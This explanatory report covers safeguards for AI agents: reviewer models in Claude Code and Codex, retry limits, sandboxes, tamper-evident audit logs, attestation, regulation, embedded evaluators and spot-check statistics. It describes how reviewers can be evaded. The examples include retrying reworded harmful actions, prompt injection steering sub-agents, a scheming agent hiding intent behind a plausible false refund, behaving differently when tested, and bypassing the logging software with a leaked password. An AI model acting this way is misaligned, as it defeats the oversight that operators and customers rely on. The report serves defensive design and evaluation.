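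Letting the reviewer read CLAUDE.md creates a risk. Anthropic does not let a project's settings files change the reviewer's rules, because whoever wrote the project could use them to grant permissions. But CLAUDE.md often comes with the project too, so the reviewer may read instructions written by a stranger.

### Passing work to sub-agents

A sub-agent receives its instructions from the main agent, and they appear where the user's message would normally be. Anything the main agent asked for would therefore look to the reviewer like something the user had authorized. This is close to Hardy's confused deputy problem, in which a program is misled into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

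Auto mode therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's real request, and it can refuse the handover. For example, if one customer complained and the shop's agent told a sub-agent to refund every order from last week, this check could stop it. If the sub-agent does start, each of its actions goes through the same tiers as any other.

When a sub-agent finishes, the reviewer checks its work again, because something the sub-agent read along the way may have redirected it. If the reviewer finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the sub-agent's report but puts a security warning at the top. The warning may protect the main agent from a misleading report, but it cannot undo what the sub-agent has already done.

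### Retries and hard denials

After a block, the session continues and the agent can try something else, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The limit matters because every retry gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. The shop's reviewer has an assumed miss rate of 20%. If an agent tried three versions of a harmful refund and the reviewer's errors were independent, at least one version would get through 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Similar requests probably get similar verdicts, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 20% if rewording a request sometimes changes the verdict.

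Unattended runs have nobody to ask for approval. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action but lets the agent continue. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also allows an agent to keep attempting something harmful.

Users could originally clear any of the reviewer's blocks by explicitly asking for the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a newer category of hard denials, which the reviewer should never approve even if the user asks. The built-in denial covers sending private data to outsiders, and companies can add more. A user who still wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

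Some defaults have become looser. In March, auto mode blocked the agent from uploading work directly to a project's main branch, but it now allows this unless another rule applies. A company that wants a person to approve those uploads has to add its own rule.

### Auto-review: a reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

Codex runs the agent's commands in a sandbox. By default, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, these commands can change files in the project and read most files on the computer, but they cannot use the network. Anything the sandbox allows runs without review. The agent has to request approval for anything else, such as downloading a package or editing a file outside the project.

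Auto-review sends that request to a second agent instead of the user. It does the same for some calls to outside services and visits to new websites. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits. In May 2026, requests still went to a person unless the user turned Auto-review on.

The reviewing agent weighs the user's intent, the setting, a written security policy and the likely impact of the action. It can approve a low-risk action, or a riskier one that the user has sufficiently authorized. OpenAI publishes the default policy, and companies can replace part of it.

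According to Trębacz and colleagues, the working agent should not make this decision itself because OpenAI optimizes it to complete tasks, which pushes it to treat an approval request as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Its decisions are also easier to test, and OpenAI can improve it without changing the working agent.

The two companies chose different inputs for their reviewers:

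| Material | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes, except simple lookups | Relevant ones |
| Results of tool calls | No, with small exceptions | Relevant ones |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

OpenAI's reviewer can also make read-only lookups, though it rarely does. Deleting remote branches needs the network, so the "clean up old branches" request would reach this reviewer too. It could read the list of branches and might find that one belongs to a colleague. But it would also read the agent's explanation and any injected text in the list, both of which Anthropic removes from its reviewer's input. Anthropic's tests support removing them, but those tests used Anthropic's own models and examples, so they do not show that OpenAI's reviewer would do better without them.

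The designs also differ in which actions they review. If a command deletes files inside the project, auto mode normally sends it to the reviewer, while Codex can run it without review because the command stays within the sandbox. But Codex's network block does not depend on a model flagging an upload as dangerous. With auto mode alone, a mistaken approval can affect anything the user's account can reach. Claude Code users can limit this risk by also turning on its sandbox.

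An agent can still do harm from inside the sandbox. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could alter a tool installed in the project, which the user's own software might later run outside the sandbox. Auto-review would not examine the change, because the agent could make it without crossing the sandbox boundary.

After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. It ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. These details come from May 2026 documentation, which predates the new version of Auto-review that OpenAI released around the start of August.

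The design has spread beyond these two companies. *Auto Mode*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Qwen Code, describes a similar two-stage reviewer that runs after fixed permission rules. Unless the user chooses a smaller model for the review, the model that does the work also reviews it. A separate call to the same model can have different instructions, but it may well make the same mistakes as the working agent.

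### Why use a check that gives no guarantee?

A model-based reviewer cannot meet Anderson's standard for a reference monitor, because it may repeatedly block a dangerous command and then allow it when the wording or context changes. Trębacz and colleagues agree that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Human and automated testers misled it into approving commands. OpenAI is working on those cases, but it does not expect systems of this kind ever to provide the guarantees of a deterministic check, which always gives the same answer to the same request.

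OpenAI defends automated review on the grounds that it "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". A fixed rule can block every force push, but it cannot allow only the ones the user asked for. Built-in controls cannot enforce most of the security rules that Yan studied, so a person, a model or a custom check has to enforce them.

Deterministic rules can also have gaps, and a rule with a gap will miss the same command every time. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval before every push may fail to match the same command written in another form. Claude Code also has a fixed check for commands that would delete the user's home folder or other critical locations, which Anthropic says can miss some of them. A sandbox is more dependable here because the operating system limits what a command can reach, however the agent writes it.

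The developers recommend using both kinds of check. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the reviewer should block pushes. But in a long session Claude Code may condense the conversation and lose that message, so Anthropic advises a deny rule for anything that must never happen. Software applies deny rules before the reviewer is involved. Hard denials are weaker than their name suggests because they are written instructions that a model has to interpret. For example, a rule against leaks won't stop an upload that the model doesn't recognize as a leak.

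The case for an automated reviewer also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every prompt carefully. When it made auto mode the default in August, it said the reviewer had matched or outperformed manual approval on every measure it tested. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

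Neither design can be relied on to stop an agent that deliberately hides its intent, a behavior researchers call scheming. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not protect against it. A scheming agent could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox without making a request. At the shop, it might issue a false $40 refund with a believable note about a broken lamp, and a reviewer that judged only that refund would have little reason to object.

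Anthropic's reviewer has a modest advantage here because it never reads the agent's explanations, so a false one cannot mislead it. It can block a dangerous action even when the agent has concealed its reason for taking it. An action that looks harmless will still pass, so both companies also point to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another system reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This can reveal a plan behind harmless-looking steps if the agent's written reasoning mentions it.

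## Audit records and who inspects them

To find a false refund that the automated reviewer let through, the shop needs an audit log. This is a record of what an agent did and under what authority, stored where the agent cannot change it.

### What one entry should contain

An outsider should be able to reconstruct an action from the records, without relying on the agent's or operator's memory. The opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording most of the items below. The right-hand column shows an invented entry for the lamp refund.

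| What an outsider needs to know | Entry for the lamp refund |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and who answers for it | refund-agent, run 7731, with model name and version; owner: head of customer service |
| On whose behalf | Customer 2208, complaint 9917 |
| Permissions then in force | One refund on order 5512, until 14:08 |
| Policy then in force | Refund rules, version 14 |
| Facts the policy used | Amount $40; no refunds to this customer in the past 30 days |
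| Decision and approval | Policy engine allowed it; automated reviewer approved it; no human approval required |
| Material the agent had read | Customer's message, 14:01 (hash 3f9a…); order 5512, 14:02 (hash c07e…) |
| Action | Refund $40 on order 5512, 14:03 |
| Result | Paid; payment provider's reference 88120 |
| Agent's stated reason | "Lamp arrived broken" |

A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and it changes if the data changes. The shop would write two linked entries, one for the decision before the payment and one for the result after it.

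The policy version matters because rules change. Suppose the shop raises its refund limit from $50 to $100 in December. A $90 refund from November would then look proper to anyone checking it against the current rules. Oswal and Cadeddu handle this by never editing a definition. Each change creates a new version, and each record points to the version that governed it.

Audit records should include the material the agent read, because it is the evidence for a prompt injection. Without it, investigators can work out what the agent did but not what led it to do so. When one agent's output becomes another agent's input, the entry should also name the first agent so that investigators can trace the action back past the second.

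Storing all this material in the log would expose customers' messages to everyone who inspects it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) stores the inputs of each tool call only as hashes, so an inspector can check the record without reading private data. But a hash can only confirm a copy that somebody still has, so if the shop deletes a customer's message, nobody can recover it from the hash. Hashing also does little to hide short, predictable values. There are only 10,000 possible refunds up to $100, counted in cents, so anyone could hash each one and find the match.

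The model should supply only the stated reason, and other software should record the rest. In a letter to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) calls the software around the model the natural place for such records because every action passes through it. But an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to edit a log stored there, so the software should immediately send each entry to a separate system.

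Infosecurity Magazine suggests that a company pick one agent in live use and one consequential action from the previous week, then try to reconstruct the action using only existing records.

### Chaining the entries together

A tamper-evident log does not stop anyone from changing an entry, but it makes the change detectable. The simplest kind uses a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it. Writing *H* for the hash function, the first three hashes are:

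*h*₁ = *H*(entry 1)
*h*₂ = *H*(entry 2, *h*₁)
*h*₃ = *H*(entry 3, *h*₂)

The four-character hashes below are invented to make the example easier to follow. Real hashes are much longer. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

| Entry | Action | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read order 5512 | none | 7c1e |
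| 2 | Refund $40 on order 5512 | 7c1e | b94d |
| 3 | Email the customer | b94d | 20fa |

If someone changes the refund in entry 2 to $90, anyone who recomputes that entry's hash gets a different result, such as e35a. Entry 3 still contains the original hash, b94d, so the mismatch shows where the change is.

A careful forger would also put e35a into entry 3. That changes entry 3's own hash, and in a longer log the forger would have to recompute every later hash too, which a computer can do quickly. But the forger cannot make the last hash come out as 20fa again, so anyone outside the shop who has kept a copy of 20fa can show that the log has changed. They can also use it to detect that someone has deleted entry 3, which the log alone would not show because entries 1 and 2 still match each other.

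Many systems also sign each entry with a secret key, which proves who wrote it. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that an operator with access to both the database and the key could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone who held an earlier export could prove the change. The shop could send its latest hash to its accountants every evening, so that only the current day's entries could be changed without detection.

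*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the keeper of the log may be dishonest. Auditors check the keeper by repeatedly demanding proof that old entries are still there and that the log still agrees with earlier versions. This protects only entries written before the keeper became dishonest, because after that the keeper can record anything.

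### One entry in a million

A hash chain is slow to check. Suppose the payment provider disputes the lamp refund and asks for proof that its entry is in the log. The shop would have to supply every later entry, or at least a hash of each, so the provider could recompute the chain up to its last hash. In a log of a million entries, that could mean hundreds of thousands of hashes.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. Software hashes every entry, then hashes those results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains. Here is the tree for four entries, where A to D are the hashes of the entries themselves:

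```
            root = H(AB, CD)
             /            \
     AB = H(A, B)     CD = H(C, D)
       /    \           /    \
      A      B         C      D
```

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the shop gives the provider that entry and two hashes, D and AB. The provider computes C from the entry, then CD from C and D, then the root from AB and CD. If the result matches the root the provider already holds, the entry was in the log. A forger would need a different entry that produced the same hash, and nobody knows how to find one.

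Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For a million entries, that is twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The provider learns nothing readable about other customers from them. At 10,000 actions a month, the shop would need 14 hashes for a log of one month's entries and would take more than eight years to reach a million.

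An ordinary Merkle tree covers a fixed set of entries, while a log keeps growing. Crosby and Wallach designed a version called a history tree, which can also prove that today's log contains all of last month's entries unchanged, and this proof too grows only with the logarithm of the log's size. In their slides, they report more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second, so their system could have logged the shop's monthly actions in about six seconds. Auditors still need to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest log keeper could maintain two logs, each consistent, and show a different one to each auditor.

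### What an intact log does not prove

An intact log shows that nobody has changed the entries, but not that every action was recorded. If somebody leaves the payment password in a file and the agent uses it to issue a refund directly through the payment provider, the refund bypasses the software that writes the log, and every hash still matches. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that a batch of records can also pass every check and still be incomplete, so an export should state which period it covers and whether it is complete. If the software cannot determine whether an export is complete, it should report it as incomplete. Oswal and Cadeddu admit they once got this wrong and have since fixed it.

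The best way to find entries missing from a log is to compare it with a count kept by another party. If the payment provider's statement lists 1,004 refunds for the month and the log holds 1,000, four are missing from the log. Omissions are harder to find when no other party keeps a count, as when an agent reads a file without recording it.

The log proves that the agent gave "Lamp arrived broken" as its reason at 14:03, but not that the reason was true. An auditor can confirm from the customer's message that the customer reported damage, but the customer may have lied. The entry would also look the same if the agent had issued the refund just to close the complaint.

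An accurate record can also describe a bad decision. Anthropic's letter gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes both groups. It had permission for every deletion, so even a perfect log would show no unauthorized action. Anthropic argues that security standards don't even have a name for such failures, because they assume harm comes from an attacker or deliberate misuse.

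### Attestation: is this the agent it claims to be?

If someone replaces the model behind the refund agent with a cheaper one, the agent's name, key and account stay the same. Every identity check still passes, and the log records the new model's actions as the old one's. Attestation is evidence of which software is running. Before the agent handles a request, Nguyen and Husain's system compares the model, its approved tools and a hash of its standing instructions with approved versions.

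They tested it on simulated organisations whose agents work together, using 14 kinds of attack. When an attacker swapped the model, the undefended system stopped none of the attempts, because the substitute simply did its job. With attestation, the system stopped all of them. It also stopped 100% of the attacks that replaced the agent's instructions, up from 27%. The full system, which also checks identity and permissions, stopped 84% of all attacks, up from 43%.

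The perfect scores show little beyond the fact that the comparisons work, since a swapped model fails the comparison by definition. The 84% is less solid because Nguyen and Husain inferred some values for three kinds of attack instead of measuring them. For the 11 kinds they measured throughout, the share of attacks stopped rose from 40% to 80%. Attestation did not help against prompt injection, where the share stopped stayed at about half, because an injected instruction changes what the agent reads but not its software. The tests also used small, old models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

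The checks together added about 174 microseconds to each request, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before (92%, against 91%). The remaining weakness is that, in the version Nguyen and Husain released, the computer hosting the agent reports which model is running. An attacker who controls that computer can falsify the report.

### Proof of execution: no record, no action

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) propose a design meant to prevent missing log entries. It assigns planning, approving, acting and recording to separate programs. Only the acting program holds the credentials that can change anything, and it must get a signed receipt from the recording program before it makes a change. At the shop, the payment software would hold the only password to the payment account and would not send a payment until the recording program had confirmed the entry. The shop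 could then check whether the log is complete by checking whether anyone else has the password, which is easier.

After a run, a program checks that the record shows a valid authorization at the start, a matching approval for every action that changed something, and no changes after a refusal. It also checks that the hashes and signatures are valid and that the saved inputs match the record. If every check passes, the system issues a certificate.

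A certificate can still be wrong, and Rhodes and Kang set a limit on how often. If *P* is the probability that someone obtains a valid certificate for a run that broke the rules, then roughly:

*P* ≤ δ + ε(record) + ε(inputs) + ε(clock)

Here δ is the chance of forging a signature or defeating the hash function, which is negligible with current methods. The other terms are the chances that an action went unrecorded, that an undeclared input affected the run, and that the recording clock went wrong. These depend on how well a company guards its passwords and runs its systems, with no mathematical guarantee that they are small, and Rhodes and Kang give no values for them. The limit also assumes that nobody has taken over the approving or recording program.

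The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a run. This slowed the simplest task, which originally took 4.1 milliseconds, by 65.9%, but slowed a batch of 50 parallel tasks by only 4.4%. If each of the shop's 10,000 monthly actions counted as one run, the delay would total 27 seconds a month. A record of eight events takes up about 1.1 kilobytes when compressed. Saving everything the agent read, so that an auditor can replay the run, may take ten to a hundred times as much space.

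The checking program rejected every altered record and every action that had bypassed approval, in 10,000 trials of each kind. As Rhodes and Kang say, this confirms only the mechanism, since the design rules out those attacks. They work for a company, AlphaBitCore, and tested the prototype on a single computer. The system will certify a harmful action if the rules permit it, and they state that a certificate does not show that the rules were well chosen.

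### Legal duties on companies that use agents

An audit can check an agent's actions, for example whether a refund followed the shop's rules, or it can check whether the company that developed the model tests it properly and has adequate safeguards. Most binding logging requirements concern agents' actions, while the outside audits that made news in late 2026 concern developers.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires logging for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The refund agent would not normally count as high-risk. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The article specifies the fields of an entry only for certain biometric systems, and it does not require a hash chain. A company could probably comply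 with a much less detailed record than the one in the table above.

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting, so the article does not generally require a person to approve each action.

Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If a problem comes to light after seven months, the company may already have lawfully deleted them, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

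These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

American brokerage firms must already supervise their business and keep records of it, whether or not they use AI. FINRA, the industry body that oversees them, added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report for 2026. According to Rhodes and Kang, the section sets out points for firms to consider on supervision, record-keeping, testing and continuous monitoring of agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The binding duties come from the underlying rules, such as FINRA's Rule 3110 on supervision and Rule 4511 on books and records. Rhodes and Kang match their design to these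 rules, but the match is their own judgment, and FINRA might not accept a certificate as proof of compliance.

### Outside audits of developers

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 addresses outside audits of AI developers through legislation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Its signatories pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to.

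Outsiders had assessed developers before the accord. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might pursue goals of their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the companies' most capable internal models. The report states that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers cannot judge whether a redaction matters.

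The shop still needs its own log alongside an assessment like this. The assessment may show that a model tends to conceal its mistakes, which would be a reason for the shop to check more refunds, but it cannot show whether the refund on order 5512 was justified. Even a complete set of refund records, however, provides little evidence of how the model would behave with more dangerous tools.

### Have the laboratories embedded their evaluators?

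In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to go beyond occasional assessments and let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun doing this with one organisation. OpenAI had signed agreements with four, but on narrower terms than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can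 require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture, a consultancy, is the most disputed choice. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

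OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo's part comes closest to an audit of what agents have done. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will receive records of behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged and the interventions that followed. It will use them to judge whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

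Apollo's project involves six people for four months and should produce two public reports. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news report, adds that OpenAI can have confidential details and some evidence removed, but cannot remove conclusions merely because they are unfavourable. The start date was unknown when OpenAI announced the agreement.

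Critics object mainly to the limits on contact with staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. The article also describes Apollo's terms. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

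Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitment under the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge of 12 September. That seems fair, because the accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, whereas Altman promised employee-like access. Mowshowitz also describes the partners as credible and the investigations as valuable, and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to start them.

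Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whichever side is right, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less from employees who think an honest answer could get them fired.

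## Track records, spot checks and the arithmetic of oversight

An agent's log is also its track record. Suppose staff have checked all 300 refunds the refund agent has issued and found no mistakes. The shop might now consider raising the $100 limit or checking less often, although 300 correct refunds are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem.

### What a clean record shows

If the agent gets a share *p* of its refunds wrong, the chance of *n* correct refunds in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a failure rate of 1% would process 300 refunds without a mistake about 5% of the time. A clean record of that length therefore makes rates above 1% unlikely, but is only weak evidence against a rate of 0.5%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about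 −3. For fewer than about 30 runs, the rule overestimates the bound, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is better.

At 1,000 refunds a month, a 1% failure rate would mean ten bad refunds monthly. The shop would need 30,000 clean refunds, or two and a half years' worth, to bring the bound down to 0.01%. One mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the shop would then need about 470 refunds to bring it down to 1%.

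*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for laboratories in which AI runs the experiments, would give a system more autonomy after enough incident-free operations, "typically hundreds", to validate its safety claims statistically. Hundreds of incident-free operations can support a claim that the incident rate is below about 1%. That may be good enough if a failure spoils a sample, but not if it starts a fire. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that the required reliability should rise with an agent's autonomy, since nobody can catch an unattended agent's errors before they take effect.

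The rule of three assumes that the same model keeps doing the same kind of task, that somebody notices every failure, and that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Each assumption can easily fail. For example, a record of $40 refunds is weak evidence of how the agent will handle $400 refunds. If staff check only 5% of 300 refunds, they check 15, and even if all 15 are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 18%.

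### Behaviour that changes under test

If an agent can tell a test from live work, a clean test record describes only how it behaves in tests. Even 30,000 clean runs in a test that the agent recognises put no bound on its failure rate in live work. The agent may behave differently in tests without any intent to deceive, for example because invented customers write clearer complaints than real ones.

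One response is to hide the tests among real work. Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design that adds invented cases with known correct behaviour to a small share of live traffic. Software then compares the agent's tool calls with the expected ones. The agent might still notice an invented customer with no order history.

The shop can avoid this problem by choosing which real refunds to check only after the agent has issued them. The agent then can't tell which refunds staff will check. But it could still know that checks are rare and risk misbehaving, and the shop learns of any harm only after the refund has been issued.

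### What a model update does to the record

When the shop replaces the model behind its agent, the old model's 300 clean refunds still show that the refund tool and the shop's rules worked, but they don't count toward the bound for the new model. The shop can get some evidence quickly by having the new model handle the old complaints in a test system. If it gets all 300 right, the 1% bound applies to complaints of that kind, provided that the model behaves the same way in live work.

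Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent's authority should not automatically continue after a change that could affect the evidence supporting it. The change could be a new model, but it could also be in the agent's instructions, tools, memory, sub-agents or surroundings. In Shajari's example, a trading agent has been tested in calm markets. A severe disruption can make the test results irrelevant even though the agent is unchanged, and its authority should then shrink, perhaps to smaller trades or to recommendations only.

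An agent's limit can also change after the system approves an action but before the action runs. Suppose the system approves and queues a trade under version 41 of the agent's authority. Before the trade runs, new evidence lowers the agent's limit and creates version 42. In Shajari's design, the software that executes the trade rejects it because its approval has the old version number. Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading.

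AWS's design calls for retesting the agent after every change to its instructions, configuration or tools. The tests include prompt injections and requests to leak data, and the release is blocked if the agent makes even one unauthorized tool call in response to any of these. A model's developer may also update it when the operator has changed nothing, so an operator who relies on a track record needs to know which model is running.

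### Graduated autonomy

Under graduated autonomy, an agent's permissions widen as it proves reliable and shrink when it fails. AWS and the Cloud Security Alliance both propose four levels:

| Level | AWS | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probation: reads and lists only | Intern: observes and reports |
| 2 | Supervised: can also write; a person approves high-risk actions | Junior: a person approves every action |
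| 3 | Trusted: can execute and modify; people review anomalies | Senior: acts within limits and notifies people afterwards |
| 4 | Autonomous: full access, with audits afterwards | Principal: acts alone within its domain and escalates unusual cases |

In AWS's version, every agent starts at level 1, however well it did in tests. Software scores it from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, using measures of accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. To move up, the agent must keep its score above the threshold for the whole window. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a set minimum, even if its other scores are high. When one agent delegates work to another, the lower of their two levels applies.

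Fifty actions are a short record. Even if all 50 succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. The refund agent, working around the clock, would take 50 actions in less than four hours. About 30 of them would be order reads and only five would be refunds, and after five clean refunds the failure rate for refunds could still be as high as 45%. An agent could therefore earn permission to move money mostly by reading orders. Keeping a separate record for each type of action would prevent this.

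The Cloud Security Alliance instead sets minimum periods of two weeks at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third. An agent also needs more than 95% accuracy to become a Senior and more than 99% to become a Principal, with no critical incidents at its current level and approval from named people. Eight weeks provide stronger evidence if the agent acts often. The refund agent would issue about 1,800 refunds in that time, enough for a bound of roughly 0.2%, while an agent that acted once each working day would only get a bound of about 7%.

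Accuracy measures based on human approval can also mislead. The Alliance requires people to accept more than 95% of a Junior agent's recommendations before it is promoted, but a reviewer who approves everything unread would give the agent a score of 100%. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, identify this weakness in their own scheme, which promotes an agent one skill at a time as people correct it less often. They recommend occasionally giving reviewers a case with a known error to see whether they catch it.

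### Does it work?

AWS reports no results for its design, and Weber and Taneja's small pilot did not test promotion. The Alliance describes one unnamed healthcare IT team, which approved more than 95% of its agent's recommendations without changes. But that agent had only reached the second level, where a person approved every action, so the case is not evidence of how agents behave once they act alone.

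*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) provides the closest thing to a measured result. It reports that agents on Microsoft's cloud network resolved more than 90% of incidents in common categories without human help. They made unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, and none visibly affected customers. Agents gain autonomy based on measures such as their success rate and how often people override them. Too many failures in one category of incident reduce an agent's autonomy for that category only.

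*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) explains how part of this system turns repeated successes into fixed procedures. At first, the agent investigates freely, but a person must approve any change it proposes. After ten successful runs with no safety violations, and with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs, software can fix the steps and use the model only to interpret information. After 50 successful runs of that version and a human review, ordinary code can take over completely.

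After ten clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 26%, and after 50 it is about 6%. That would be weak evidence for an agent that could still improvise. It is more useful here because each promotion leaves the model less to decide, and fixed code does the same thing every time. The record can still go out of date. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and the code could no longer read it. The system automatically moved the procedure back to the version that used a model, then promoted it again after a series of clean runs.

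Over eight months, fixed code went from handling none of the incidents to handling about 45% of them. These are Microsoft's own figures from a single system. Malik did not compare it with a system whose permissions never changed, so the figures do not show that promotion and demotion caused the results. At tens of thousands of incidents a month, a rate just under 5% could also mean hundreds of unnecessary repairs.

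### How much a spot check finds

Once the shop stops approving refunds in advance, it can still check a random sample afterwards. Let *s* be the share of actions that staff review and *r* their catch rate when they review a harmful one. The chance that they find any particular harmful action is *sr*. If there are *k* harmful actions, the chance of noticing at least one is:

1 − (1 − *sr*)ᵏ

| Harmful actions | 5% reviewed, perfect reviewer | 5% reviewed, 80% catch rate | 20% reviewed, perfect reviewer |
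|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 56% | 99% |
| 60 | 95% | 91% | almost 100% |

Reviewing 5% of the shop's refunds means 50 reviews a month. Checks at this rate would probably expose an agent that regularly refunds the wrong order, and the shop could then fix the cause. They would probably miss a single leak of the customer database, and even if they caught it, it would be too late. Spot checks therefore suit frequent, minor harm. For rare, severe harm, the shop has to block the action or check every instance before it runs.

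The formula assumes that each harmful action gives the reviewer a separate chance to recognise it. If reviewers don't know that a certain kind of refund is fraudulent, their catch rate for it is zero however many examples they see.

The shop need not sample all cases at the same rate. It could check every refund above $75 and 2% of the rest, or concentrate on cases in which the agent seems unsure. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, looked for the cheapest human review that would bring an agent up to a required reliability. It tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer, and an oversight policy determined which answers went to a clinician.

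GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly on its own, and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. Clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers to raise its accuracy to 76%, but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. This is probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its errors better. So agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of checking. But an agent's stated confidence won't reveal errors it makes confidently or harm it is trying to hide, so the shop should keep some checks random.

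### Why most alarms are false

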